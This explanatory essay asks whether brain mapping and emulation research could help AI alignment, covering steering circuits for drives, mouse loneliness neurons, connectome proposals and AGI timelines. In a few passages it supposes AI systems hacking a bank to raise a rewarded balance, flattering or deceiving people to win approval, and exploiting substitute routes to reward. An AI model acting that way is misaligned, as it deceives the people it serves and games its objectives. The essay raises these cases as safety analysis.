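In *Two subsystems* (2026), part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is close to random early in life and becomes useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific rules set by the genome, such as "When I'm cold, get goosebumps."

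One of the steering subsystem's main functions is to send reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses this to explain how similar kinds of cortex learn different things. A squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts, and a human's for gaining status. In the same way, one machine-learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

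The steering subsystem also processes sensory input of its own. For example, a mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird. The superior colliculus, an innate visual area in the brainstem, can trigger this response because the genome can specify which of its neurons detect such shapes and connect them to the circuit for running. The visual cortex could also learn to recognise these shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to that circuit.

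If Byrnes is right, a copy of the cortex alone would have no goals. Jeff Hawkins, who works on AI modelled on the cortex, sees this as a reason not to worry about catastrophic accidents. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. An AI that acts in the world needs a reward function, the rule that determines which outcomes count as good, and a programmer has to write it.

Programmers will probably have to include some human-like drives, such as curiosity, or the AI won't learn much. They could leave out compassion, guilt and the sense of fairness, because intelligence doesn't seem to depend on them. Byrnes's main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths lack some of the usual social instincts but can still plan, talk and do science. Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase the balance of a bank account, though that one would work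 only until the AI became capable enough to hack the bank.

Byrnes expects programmers to do something like this by default, because such rewards are easy to write and produce impressive results early on, while nobody knows how to write a reward that produces kindness. Since evolution produced brains that often care about others, he wants to find out how it did so before anyone builds brain-like AI. He also says that nobody yet knows how to write any drive that would reliably keep a very capable AI under control, so even a fully understood human drive would only be a starting point.

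### The need for company in a mouse

A mouse's need for company is one of the best-understood social drives. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female siblings for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting. After five days alone, an hour together was enough to satisfy them. The need for company therefore behaves much like hunger, growing with deprivation and fading once the animal has had enough.

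The team looked for the neurons responsible by using tiny implanted microscopes to record calcium signals in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as a companion arrived. Another was silent during isolation and became active at the reunion. The team identified the genes that these "isolation" and "reunion" neurons express, then bred mice in which light could switch each group on or off.

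Switching on the isolation neurons made mice seek contact even when they had been living in a group. The mice also avoided a chamber where light switched these neurons on, which suggests that their activity is unpleasant. Switching the neurons off after isolation reduced the mice's interest in company. Activating the reunion neurons had roughly the opposite effects. It made isolated mice less sociable, and mice preferred the chamber where these neurons were activated. But switching them off at a reunion didn't make the mice more sociable. Liu and colleagues suggest that their experiment missed some of the neurons or that other circuits also signal when a mouse has had enough company.

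The team traced the wiring with a modified rabies virus, which crosses one synapse backwards. They found 12 regions that send signals to the isolation neurons, and that reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons. About 80% of reunion neurons are inhibitory, so this connection probably explains why company quiets the isolation neurons.

The effects of the isolation neurons depend on which of their outputs is active. Stimulating their fibres in the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, made mice avoid a place but didn't change their eating or social behaviour. Stimulating their fibres in the arcuate nucleus, which helps control appetite, made mice eat less but didn't make them avoid anything. The reunion neurons connect to a region that supplies dopamine to the brain's reward system, and dopamine in the reward system rose when mice met.

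The circuit detects company largely through touch. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still became as eager for company as mice housed alone. When reunited, mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company. Running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons. After 30 trips through the tunnel, isolated mice wanted less company than before.

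A connectome could have shortened some of this work. Viral tracing finds only the partners of cells that researchers have already chosen, and it doesn't show how many synapses each connection has. Other methods are slower or less reliable. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, a study of hunger, had to test pairs of neurons with electrodes to find out which were connected. It also warns that its tracer can travel backwards, so a labelled cell may not be a target. A connectome would show every chemical synapse onto the isolation neurons and could reveal how touch signals reach them. It might also reveal similar circuits that nobody has thought to look for.

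It would not have shown that activity in the isolation neurons is unpleasant, or that the need for company grows over several days. It also would not necessarily explain why some mice need more company than others. Liu and colleagues compared a strongly affected strain with a moderately affected one and found similar numbers of isolation neurons after three days alone, but the neurons were more active in the strongly affected strain.

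### How can an innate circuit respond to a learned concept?

People can sense touch from birth, but they must learn to recognize many of the things that trigger their emotions. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, yet his hypothalamus has no innate representation of a scientist. The learning subsystem acquires one, but evolution could not have specified in advance which neurons would hold it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

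His solution is a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Fear of spiders is the simplest example:

1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to something small and dark skittering towards the body, and triggers a flinch.
2. A predictor, probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and tries to predict the flinch just before it happens.
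3. The difference between the prediction and what happened adjusts the predictor. Connections from neurons that help it predict a flinch get stronger, and the others weaken.
4. After enough practice, the predictor can trigger the reaction by itself. The word "spider" may now be enough.

The genome only has to specify the detector, the reaction and a predictor for the reaction. The steering subsystem never has to represent a spider as a concept. Marblestone reports that Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such predictors. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggests that they predict things like "Am I talking to a friend?" and "Should I laugh now?"

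Compassion is harder to explain, because no sense organ detects another person's pleasure. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that seeing a face or hearing a voice briefly stops the cortex from attending to one's own bodily feelings. The cortex then represents what the other person seems to feel. A predictor trained on one's own pleasure and displeasure reads this representation and passes the result to the steering subsystem.

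The steering subsystem then turns the other person's feelings into a reward of roughly *a × f × p*, where *p* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, *a* is how important the encounter feels, and *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pleasure and an enemy's pain are therefore both rewarding. Byrnes is confident about the predictors but much less so about this circuit, which he calls "oversimplified at best".

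Animal studies support parts of the account. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so even a small brain can use many separate training signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song of an older bird. This shows that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned.

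Nobody has found the proposed circuit for compassion. Part of it would be a signal in the steering subsystem that the animal is thinking of another member of its species. Byrnes suggests looking for that signal by finding an innate detector, such as one for faces, and then studying one by one the cells it connects to. A connectome would list those cells.

### What cell types reveal about the two subsystems

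If the steering subsystem is a large collection of separate rules, it should need many specialised kinds of cell, while the learning subsystem should be able to reuse a few kinds many times. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a February 2026 preprint, argues that recent atlases of the mouse brain show this pattern. The atlases sort neurons into thousands of types by which genes they use. The greatest variety is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, not in the cortex and cerebellum, which have the most neurons.

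The preprint describes the pattern with a power law, in which the number of cell types grows in proportion to *Nᵇ*, where *N* is the number of neurons. Doubling the neurons less than doubles the cell types in learning regions, where *b* is below 1, and more than doubles them in steering regions, where *b* is above 1. The preprint compares the pattern in learning regions to enlarging a neural network without changing its code, and the pattern in steering regions to tax software, which grows as programmers add rules for special cases.

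The variety of cells is good evidence because the atlases were made for other purposes. The interpretation is less independent, since Byrnes inspired the preprint's two-part division and helped with the writing. The pattern also supports a weaker claim, that deep regions do many different jobs. Swallowing, for instance, requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing, which could account for several unusual cell types that have nothing to do with reward.

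The thalamus is an awkward case because Byrnes groups it with the learning regions, yet it belongs to one of the most varied parts of the brain. The steering regions also change during life. In the hunger study, briefly stimulating a hunger neuron caused a lasting reduction in the excitatory input to a neuron that suppresses appetite. Puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter innate circuits too. The preprint compares such changes to updating a variable in a program. That seems reasonable, but it means a connectome would record the settings of only one animal at one time.

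Stimulating particular cells gives more direct evidence. In rodents, it can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state like loneliness. Doctors have caused despair, shame and reckless generosity in people by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus. Researchers could therefore learn about drives by mapping these regions, even if Byrnes has put some parts of the brain in the wrong subsystem.

### Five brains for $150 million

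No one has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Marblestone and Payne want a temporary nonprofit, funded through the US National Science Foundation, to map five brains from animals with contrasting social behaviour. They refer to five species but list only four.

They chose a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs. Tree shrews are very territorial and more closely related to primates than the other species are. Naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, so their brains might produce cooperation in a different way. Mapping several species should help researchers tell features that mammals share from those peculiar to one animal.

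| Year | Planned milestone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the microscopes and release a pilot volume of 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | Finish the male mouse, with the main neurotransmitters and cell types labelled |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Add three more species and invite alignment researchers to search for steering circuits |
| 5 | Finish the datasets and open the facility to outside users |

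Microscopes, robots and data storage would cost about $50 million, and five years of operation would cost the other $100 million. Marblestone and Payne expect the cost of a connectome to be closer to $30 million soon, well below most other forecasts. The schedule is also ambitious. The pilot would be about a thousand times larger than the tissue sample that Payne's company, E11 Bio, used to test its barcodes, and a whole mouse brain is 50 times larger still.

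The comparison would include only one brain for most of the species, so researchers couldn't easily tell a species difference from an individual one, or from a mapping error like the one that probably caused the apparent sex difference in the flies' smell system. Mice and prairie voles also differ in much more than how they form pairs, so a better comparison might be between prairie voles and a closely related vole that doesn't form lasting pairs, or between the two mouse strains that differ in their need for company.

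There is no public sign that Congress has funded the proposal. IFP, the think tank that published it, still lists it among projects that "need people to build them". The closest federal programme seems to be a call for proposals that NIH (2026) posted in May for technology to map the wiring of entire brains. It aims to treat brain disorders, not to make AI safer.

### Would the maps help safety more than capability?

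Marblestone and Payne would publish the maps openly, so anyone trying to build more capable AI could use them too. Byrnes supports connectomics anyway, because he expects it to reveal much more about the steering subsystem than about the learning subsystem.

Byrnes thinks that if researchers work out how the cortex learns before they understand social drives, people will be able to build capable brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He would much prefer the opposite order, with a long gap in between. But most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how reward signals change what an animal learns, while he wants to know how the brain calculates those signals.

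Connectomes could help correct this imbalance, he argues. The synapses in an adult's cortex are like the weights of a trained neural network, which store what the network has learned but give only indirect evidence of how it learned. Researchers have also studied the structure of the cortex for decades, so another map would add relatively little. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of small, idiosyncratic circuits, and researchers have mostly traced only those relevant to a disease. Hunger, for example, is well studied because of obesity.

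The comparison with trained weights is helpful but incomplete, because a map also shows the network's architecture, which can offer clues to how it learns. The elephantnose fish map, for example, helped researchers model how a brain circuit learns. If maps of the cortex were as informative, they would be more useful for advancing AI capabilities than Byrnes expects.

Understanding the *steering* subsystem might improve capability too. Marblestone told Patel that AI researchers have neglected the brain's reward functions, and that these functions may partly explain why people learn so much from so little data. If he is right, AI companies could use maps of reward circuits to make their systems learn faster. Byrnes himself lists curiosity and attention to language among the drives that a capable AI may need.

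Some people, including Flourish, already hope to use brain data to improve AI. Payne gives more human-like AI as one reason for mapping whole brains.

Another argument goes further, holding that emulation research is net harmful because AI developers could use its partial results long before an emulation worked. On this view, solving 5% to 95% of the problem does harm, and only complete success does good. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data makes this worse. Training a missing part to be useful is easier than making it work as it does in a human, so the result becomes more capable without becoming more human.

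This objection applies less strongly to maps of drives, because people can benefit from them without emulating a brain. The critic who raises it says, without much confidence, that connectomics might be an exception. Byrnes agrees that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AI. So on connectomics, they disagree mostly about how much a wiring diagram reveals about learning.

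So far, Byrnes seems to have the better case. The language models that have driven recent progress are based very little on the brain, so one more map of cortex would probably not speed up AI much. His argument is stronger for mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem than for mapping a whole brain, because mapping only those regions would provide much of the safety benefit while revealing less about the cortex. However, axons from elsewhere would appear as fragments with no known origin, as they do in the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

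### What a wiring diagram would leave unanswered

Mouse drives may differ from human ones in ways that matter for AI. Mice rely heavily on touch to detect company, while human newborns pay special attention to faces and speech. Liu and colleagues studied only females, because males might have fought or mated after being isolated. Some results differed even between the two mouse strains, only one of which preferred the cloth tunnel after isolation. Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Studies of human tissue would help, and NINDS lists a project to map connections in the human brainstem. But nobody is close to a synapse-level map of those regions in a person.

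Wiring diagrams also leave out neuropeptides, which seem to be especially important for drives. A small group of cells in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons, makes mice hungry. Stimulating them makes a mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them can make it starve. Yet these neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) showed that briefly stimulating the neurons before food arrived was enough to make mice eat afterwards.

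*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traced this delayed effect to a neuropeptide called NPY. When the neurons couldn't release NPY, stimulating them in this way no longer made mice eat. Removing GABA, the transmitter the neurons use at ordinary synapses, didn't stop the mice from eating. A standard wiring diagram would have shown the synapses but not the NPY signaling, which mattered most in this experiment.

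Newer maps can include some of the missing chemistry. Google Research describes a dataset that combines the structure of neurons with their molecular type across an entire vertebrate brain. To map drives, researchers would also need to know which cells have receptors for each neuropeptide and how far that neuropeptide spreads.

Another objection is that human drives don't make people reliably good. In Byrnes's proposal, the circuit that produces compassion also produces spite towards enemies. He thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked, because other people are often looking at us when we notice how they feel. An AI with this drive might try to win approval by behaving well, but it might also flatter or deceive people to get it.

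This is an argument for understanding the circuit instead of copying it. In the formula *a × f × p*, a programmer could prevent *f* from becoming negative, which would remove the reward for an enemy's pain. It is unclear whether the AI would still behave sensibly towards people who wanted to harm it. The wish to be liked would be harder to remove if, as Byrnes thinks, it comes from the same part of the circuit as compassion.

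Drives can also go wrong when an animal's surroundings change. People evolved to want calorie-rich food when it was scarce, and now many of them eat too much sugar. An AI's surroundings would be even less like those in which the drives evolved. It might find that the easiest way to get its reward is through a substitute, much as a cloth tunnel satisfied part of a mouse's need for company.

Finally, researchers would have to turn the wiring into a reward function, which is hard even for the hunger circuit, which they have studied for decades. Knowable Magazine reports that mice avoid a place where researchers activate their AgRP neurons, which suggests that hunger is a punishment. Chen and colleagues found evidence that the same neurons positively reinforce behaviour, presumably by making food more rewarding. If *h* is hunger, the first account suggests a reward of *−h*, and the second a reward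 of *h* multiplied by the amount of food. An AI with the first reward would try to reduce *h* by any available means, while an AI with the second would have a reason to keep *h* high. Both accounts may be partly right, and the wiring alone can't show how much each contributes.

It is also hard to tell from wiring which parts of a circuit are essential. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that adult mice starve if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, but that destroying the same neurons in newborns hardly affects feeding. Researchers would therefore need experiments as well as maps to work out what a drive circuit does. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not be enough to steer an artificial superintelligence.

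## Can these results help alignment if emulation comes too late?

If the heads of the leading AI laboratories are right, AGI will arrive about two decades before a human emulation. The brain maps and models made along the way might still help make AGI safe, but they describe flies, fish and pieces of mouse cortex. Companies are building language models, which are quite different from animal brains and are trained on text and then by reinforcement learning.

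### When might each arrive?

Schons thinks a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could exist in three to eight years. He guesses that, if that succeeds, a mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these guesses optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would mean the late 2060s at the earliest. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports an older forecast by Sandberg, with a median arrival date of 2064 for whole-brain emulation.

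Schons also has in mind a generic human brain assembled from many people's data. The safety proposals need copies of particular, trusted people, which would come even later.

Most forecasts for AGI are much earlier. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

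At least one serious forecast puts AGI later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters. The panel's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. If the panel is right and Schons's optimistic date holds, emulation might not come too late.

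Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics were among those who most underestimated AI progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18. If delays grew in proportion over longer periods, which is a big assumption, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. A mouse emulation might be close by 2035, but a human one would not.

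*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue between Sandberg and others about a much faster route to emulation, proposed by David Dalrymple, who had earlier tried to simulate the worm. The organiser calls the plan "huge if true". One obstacle they discuss is giving each neuron a barcode. E11 Bio has since tested its barcodes on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain is about 120 million times larger.

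### The case against relying on emulation

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most detailed argument that emulation won't matter. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish. Its author, djbinder, appears to be Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, judging by the matching biography on MATS's page *Damon Binder*. He made many of the estimates with Claude, an AI model that also wrote most of the appendices, so the estimates are best read as rough calculations.

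Binder starts with the scan. A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, so imaging one with electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. He estimates that this would cost around $100 billion, assuming fairly cheap microscopes. If each microscope cost $5 million, plus the same again for maintenance, the total would be closer to $500 billion.

Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper. Imaging a human brain at LICONN's demonstrated speed would take about 900,000 microscope-years, but faster optics like ExA-SPIM's might cut that to 16,000, for about $4 billion. This estimate assumes the two methods can be combined, and it covers only one round of staining. Each further round, to label more kinds of molecule, would add proportionally to the time and cost. Schons simply multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for a first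 human connectome at current prices.

The memo then asks how soon an emulation could follow if AGI came first and helped to build it. Binder allows 3 to 12 months to work out the rules by which neurons respond and learn, 2 to 4 months to test the whole method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a person. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. He considers six months barely possible, if everything works the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment. (His summary says "several years", which is gloomier than his own arithmetic.)

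The learning rules are the least certain part. Researchers would have to grow neurons, stimulate them, and then destroy them to see what had changed inside them. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. One million measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

A finished emulation would also be expensive to run. Binder's central estimate is 20,000 H100 chips, which at $2 an hour each comes to $40,000 an hour. He thinks an emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times what a senior professional costs. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Writing a 2,000-word document would cost a few cents with the AI model and about a million times more with the emulation. By his estimate,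 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could support only about 50 emulations, far fewer than the thousands of trusted copies that some people in AI safety had imagined.

Binder doubts that the copies would deserve so much trust anyway, because small errors in the learning rules could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". He also sees little need to study human values through an emulation, because language models already learn a great deal about them from text, and researchers can question living people without killing them. He concedes that if neuroscience has something to teach about reward circuits or how values form, researchers will learn it long before anyone finishes an emulation.

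### How strong is that case?

Binder's concession doesn't appear in his estimate of what the research is worth. He calculates that $100 million spent now would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, and that this could matter only if the world had paused AI development. Otherwise, AI would have moved on before emulations were ready. His inputs are:

- a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle
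- a 10% chance, given that, that politics would allow a global moratorium
- a 0.3% chance that the time saved gets emulations finished before the moratorium collapses
- a reduction of 10 percentage points in existential risk if it does

Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million. The inputs are guesses, as Binder accepts, and the result would be 25 times higher if both 10% figures were 50%. A more basic problem is that the calculation counts only the value of finished emulations. It leaves out anything researchers learn along the way about why animals want company or care for their young. It is a reasonable argument against paying for emulation, but it has very little bearing on whether to fund brain maps.

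A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently Steven Byrnes, draws a similar distinction. His default guess, weakly held, is that research described only as emulation does more harm than good, but some connectomics projects are among the things he is most enthusiastic about. He wasn't replying to Binder, but his view shows that someone can share most of the memo's pessimism and still want brains to be mapped.

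The comparison with AI labour defeats the idea of a large emulated workforce. It matters much less if people want only a few emulations to study or consult, since running one all year at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million. Binder argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, but this is partly a point about today's tools. An emulation would also be software, and just as open to inspection.

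Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is another reason not to give up on emulation entirely. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) discusses former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI will probably come either this decade or much later. Koene suggests that if it doesn't come this decade, emulation would be worth having as an alternative. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

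Emulation research risks helping AI developers, but Binder estimates in the memo that $100 million of it would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because recent AI has drawn so little on neuroscience. This estimate is an average based on past progress, so it is a poor guide to the critics' main worry, which is a rare discovery that makes AI much more capable.

### Could AI finish the maps quickly?

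AI has already greatly sped up the software side of this work. According to a headline in 新智元's Chinese news report *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), Google spent ten years mapping the fly's brain, and a master's student with GPT-6 had it flying in a video game in two days. The difference in speed is real, although a video of the fly flying proves little about the brain model.

The physical work is harder to speed up. Wellcome's 2023 plan for a mouse connectome allowed up to 17 years, including five for imaging. If AI did all the computing and proofreading instantly, the imaging would still take five years, so the project would go only about three and a half times faster. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps of whole-brain emulation greatly, but he says the process has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and that chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go.

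Imaging a mouse brain takes about 80 microscope-years with the fastest electron microscopes, so 320 of them could do it in three months, at a cost of $1.6 billion ($5 million each). With the faster expansion microscopy that Binder hopes for, about 27 much cheaper machines might be enough. If someone gets that method to work, a mouse map would be feasible soon after AGI, or even before it.

The remaining errors would be a bigger obstacle for a human brain than for a mouse brain. Even at PATHFINDER's speed, correcting a human connectome would take about 9 million person-years. Proofreading would have to become almost fully automatic, and Binder expects this to happen after AGI.

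Researchers also need more than a map to understand a drive. Liu and colleagues, for example, had to isolate mice for days to make them lonely, and software can't shorten that time. AI could choose better experiments and analyse the results sooner, but researchers would still have to breed the animals and wait for each experiment to run.

### Seven routes from the brain to safer AI

For anyone trying to make AI safe before AGI arrives, the more urgent question is whether neuroscience can help with current systems. Mineault and colleagues set out seven ways it might. They sort safety problems into three kinds: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting an AI to do what people intend) and assurance (being able to check that it does). Some of the seven ways are attempts to simulate a human mind, which would bear on all three kinds of problem.

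| Route | Main aim | Does it need a wiring diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy how sensory systems represent the world | Robustness | No, mainly recordings |
| Train a model of brain and body on recordings and behaviour | Simulation | No |
| Build a detailed biophysical model of a brain | Simulation | Yes |
| Scale up models of human reasoning | Simulation, assurance | No |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | No |
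| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | Specification | It could help |
| Apply neuroscience methods to interpretability | Assurance | It could provide test cases |

Only one of the seven proposals clearly requires a connectome, and it amounts to emulation. Mineault and colleagues call such models "many years out" and computationally very inefficient. In late 2024, they also described many of the proposals as embryonic and scattered across blog posts, white papers and short talks.

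**Sensory systems.** Image-recognition networks can fail on pictures with deliberate changes that a person would hardly notice. Animals cope with unfamiliar scenes much better, so the plan is to build an accurate model of a visual system, work out what makes the system robust, and give AI the same property. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex is a good start on the first step, but its tests measured how well it predicts neurons' activity, not whether it can help make an AI harder to fool.

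That step would be useful for language models that also process images, but it wouldn't help much with a model that perceives its situation correctly and still selects a harmful action.

**Whole minds from recordings.** The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The model may come too late to be useful, because on Hassabis's forecast AGI would arrive before the team had finished collecting the data. The zebrafish forecasts sometimes barely beat a simple guess, which suggests the model will also be hard to build and may not work.

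**Brain data as training data.** Another idea is to adjust an AI so that it represents things more as a human brain does, in the hope that it will then generalise more as people do. The Fudan simulation wasn't built for this purpose, but it gives a rough sense of how much brain scans contain. Driven by one man's scans, it accounted for about a third of the variation in his ratings of pictures, all of which was already available from the ratings themselves. To be worth using, brain data would have to reveal something about people's values that they can't report, or teach an AI those values with far fewer examples.

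**Rewards.** Language models receive rewards during reinforcement learning, and programmers could make those rewards level off, much as drives such as the need for company fade when an animal has had enough. An AI trained this way might have less reason to pursue one aim regardless of the consequences. But watching a mouse is enough to learn that drives fade. A wiring diagram adds detail about how the brain detects company or food, and much of that detail concerns touch, smell and hormones, which a language model doesn't have.

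The route makes more sense for the brain-like AI that Byrnes worries about than for language models. The best argument for using it with language models is that a model can know what people value without caring about it. It can describe compassion accurately and still behave badly, so training on human writing may not be enough. It would be useful to know what makes people care, but nobody can yet say whether the answer would apply to language models, which acquire their dispositions so differently.

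**Interpretability.** Researchers who study how a language model produces its answers already have what connectomics is trying to provide for brains. They have every connection and its exact strength, and they can record all the activity, change any part and run the model again. They still can't reliably predict what the model will do, which should lower expectations of what a mouse connectome would reveal about values.

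A fly could still be a useful test case, because biologists have independent evidence about what many of its neurons do. For example, when Pugliese and colleagues pruned their simulation to find the fly's walking circuit, the same three neurons usually remained, but a second team's circuit included only one of them. Interpretability researchers prune artificial networks in a similar way. The fly result suggests that pruning can repeatedly find a circuit that is sufficient in a model without finding everything the real system uses.

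A second warning comes from a simulated fly with a body, which found food about as well with scrambled wiring as with the real wiring once a programmer had fixed a single number. Anyone who claims that a particular part of a language model controls some behaviour should run the same kind of control. Applying this lesson takes little effort and no further brain maps, though researchers could also learn it from artificial networks with a known, planted mechanism.

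### How does this compare with ordinary alignment research?

Alignment researchers can also work directly on the models that companies are building. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being tempted to misbehave. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

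These results concern older models, and good behaviour in fictional dilemmas doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a far more capable system. But Kutasov and colleagues changed how a language model behaves and measured the change. Studies based on the fly and mouse maps measure neurons, animals and simulated bodies, so they can't yet show that neuroscience would work better. The Claude experiments also support Binder's view that text contains much of what an AI needs to learn about human values, because the training that worked consisted largely of written advice, explanations and stories.

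To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could give one copy of a language model this kind of training and train another copy with a reward based on a hypothesis from neuroscience, spending the same amount on each. They could then test both on situations neither had seen. If the second copy did better, that would be much stronger evidence for the neuroscience route than any brain map.

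### Which future would make the maps useful?

If language models or similar systems become AGI within a few years, connectomics will probably contribute little to making them safe. The most useful results would be testing practices, such as the use of rewired controls, and any gains in robust vision. Maps of drives would arrive too late and describe a learner unlike these systems. E11 Bio aims to complete a first mouse connectome in late 2029, around the end of the period in which Hassabis expects AGI.

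The maps would matter far more if progress with language models stalled and AI that learns like a brain replaced them. Its programmers would have to choose its drives, and neuroscience would be almost their only source of information about how a drive such as compassion works. There would probably also be more time, because the change of method may take years. Marblestone and Payne's five-year plan, if it began in 2027, would finish in 2032. But maps of cortex would also be more useful to people trying to build such an AI, so the order in which brain regions were mapped would matter a great deal.

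A pause in AI development would help all these projects, but how much would depend on its timing. If the pause came after AGI and people could still use the AGI for research, a year or two might be enough for a first human emulation, by Binder's figures. If it came before AGI, researchers would have to do most of the work themselves, and Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s. Few people expect governments to hold a pause for 20 years. Mapping five mammal brains and labelling their reward circuits would require a much shorter pause.
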